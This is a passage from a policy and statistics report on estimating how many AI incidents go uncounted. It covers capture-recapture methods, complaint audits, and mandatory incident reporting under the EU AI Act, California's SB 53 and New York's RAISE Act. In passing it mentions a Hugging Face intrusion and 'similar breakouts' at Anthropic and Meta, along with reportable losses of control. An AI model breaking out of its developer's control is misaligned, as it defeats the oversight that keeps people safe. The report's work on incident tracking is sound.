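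The auditors can improve the estimate of the total by checking how many of the 50,000 complaints describe incidents in the database. Suppose the answer is 500, including the five in the sample. Those incidents are known, so only the 15 that were new to the database need scaling up:

N = n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁ / ψ = 5 + 495 + 15 / 0.01 = 2,000

Here n₁₁ is the number of incidents in both the database and the audit, n₁₀ the number only in the database, n₀₁ the number only in the audit, and ψ the share of complaints the auditors investigated. The standard error is about 385, compared with about 440 for the audit alone and 770 for the Lincoln-Petersen formula, which also gives an estimate of 2,000. The advantage over the audit alone grows with the database's coverage. If 15 of the 20 incidents had been in the database, the standard error would have been about 220.

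The method also corrects for false entries in the database. Suppose the database appears to contain 600 of the complaints, six of which are in the sample, and the auditors confirm only five of the six as AI incidents. The estimated share of genuine entries is 5/6, so the 600 entries represent about 500 incidents and the estimated total is still 2,000.

An analyst with several databases combines them into one list of every incident that appears in at least one. Ge and colleagues explain that dependence between the original lists then no longer matters. For example, the AIID and AIAAIC could copy incidents from each other freely without biasing the estimate.

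Auditors can also choose complaints more efficiently. Suppose software flags 5,000 of the 50,000 complaints as likely AI incidents, and 1,600 of the 2,000 incidents are among them. Auditing 250 flagged and 250 unflagged complaints, and scaling up each group separately, would reduce the audit's standard error from about 440 to about 300. Auditors need the unflagged complaints to estimate how many incidents the software missed.

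An audit of complaints will undercount AI incidents if some complaints don't contain enough evidence to show that AI was involved. An incident with several complaints is more likely to be selected, so the analyst must give it less weight. Most importantly, the audit can't count incidents that nobody complained about. Its total is therefore an estimated minimum for all incidents, but the estimate doesn't depend on how databases are related.

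The main practical obstacle is getting access to suitable records. Companies hold user complaints and bug reports, and Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool incident data from their policyholders. The OECD could audit a random sample of the news events that AIM's software discards. This would show how many published incidents AIM misses, but not how many incidents the press never reports.

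### Mandatory reports as additional lists

Laws that require companies to report incidents could supply lists that don't depend on the press. By December 2026, the EU and California had such laws in force, at least in part, and New York's was due to take effect in 2027. None of them yet provided a list that an outside analyst could use.

The EU AI Act has the widest scope. Its Article 73 requires reports to national authorities about serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. According to DLA Piper (2025), these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An unlawfully discriminatory credit decision might therefore qualify, even if no newspaper covered it.

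Those reports will not start soon, because amendments the EU published in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as employment and policing, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It adds that the European Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73.

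The amendments may eventually make matching easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will receive incident reports directly from the providers it alone supervises, such as those that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Other reports will still go to national authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

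Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

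Early experience suggests that the office's list is incomplete. OpenAI notified the office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and that the law doesn't clearly define how serious an incident must be to require one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected.

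California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. It requires large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

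The reports are also confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature and other parts of government. A published total would not be enough for capture-recapture, because an analyst needs to know which of the reported incidents also appear in the public databases.

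New York's RAISE Act likewise covers only a few frontier developers, and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. It does not require anyone to publish the reports. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the law will miss many risks from AI agents and openly available models. They also warn that it gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that no standards exist for describing AI incidents.

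If these reports became available, an analyst would have to limit the comparison to database entries that meet the same legal threshold, because differing definitions inflate the estimate. Few incidents may remain. The lists would also not be fully independent, because press coverage can prompt a company to file a report, and a company that reports an incident may also announce it.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would produce more reports and could increase their overlap with public databases that include such events.

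Authorities could match the reports they receive with a dated copy of the AIID and, without revealing any confidential report, publish three numbers for each type of harm: incidents in both lists, only in the official list and only in the AIID. The first two numbers would be enough to calculate the share of officially reported incidents that were also in the AIID.

Aviation shows the value of keeping reports from several sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One system supplies most of the reports, and at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff were the source of 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%, which other sources had also reported.
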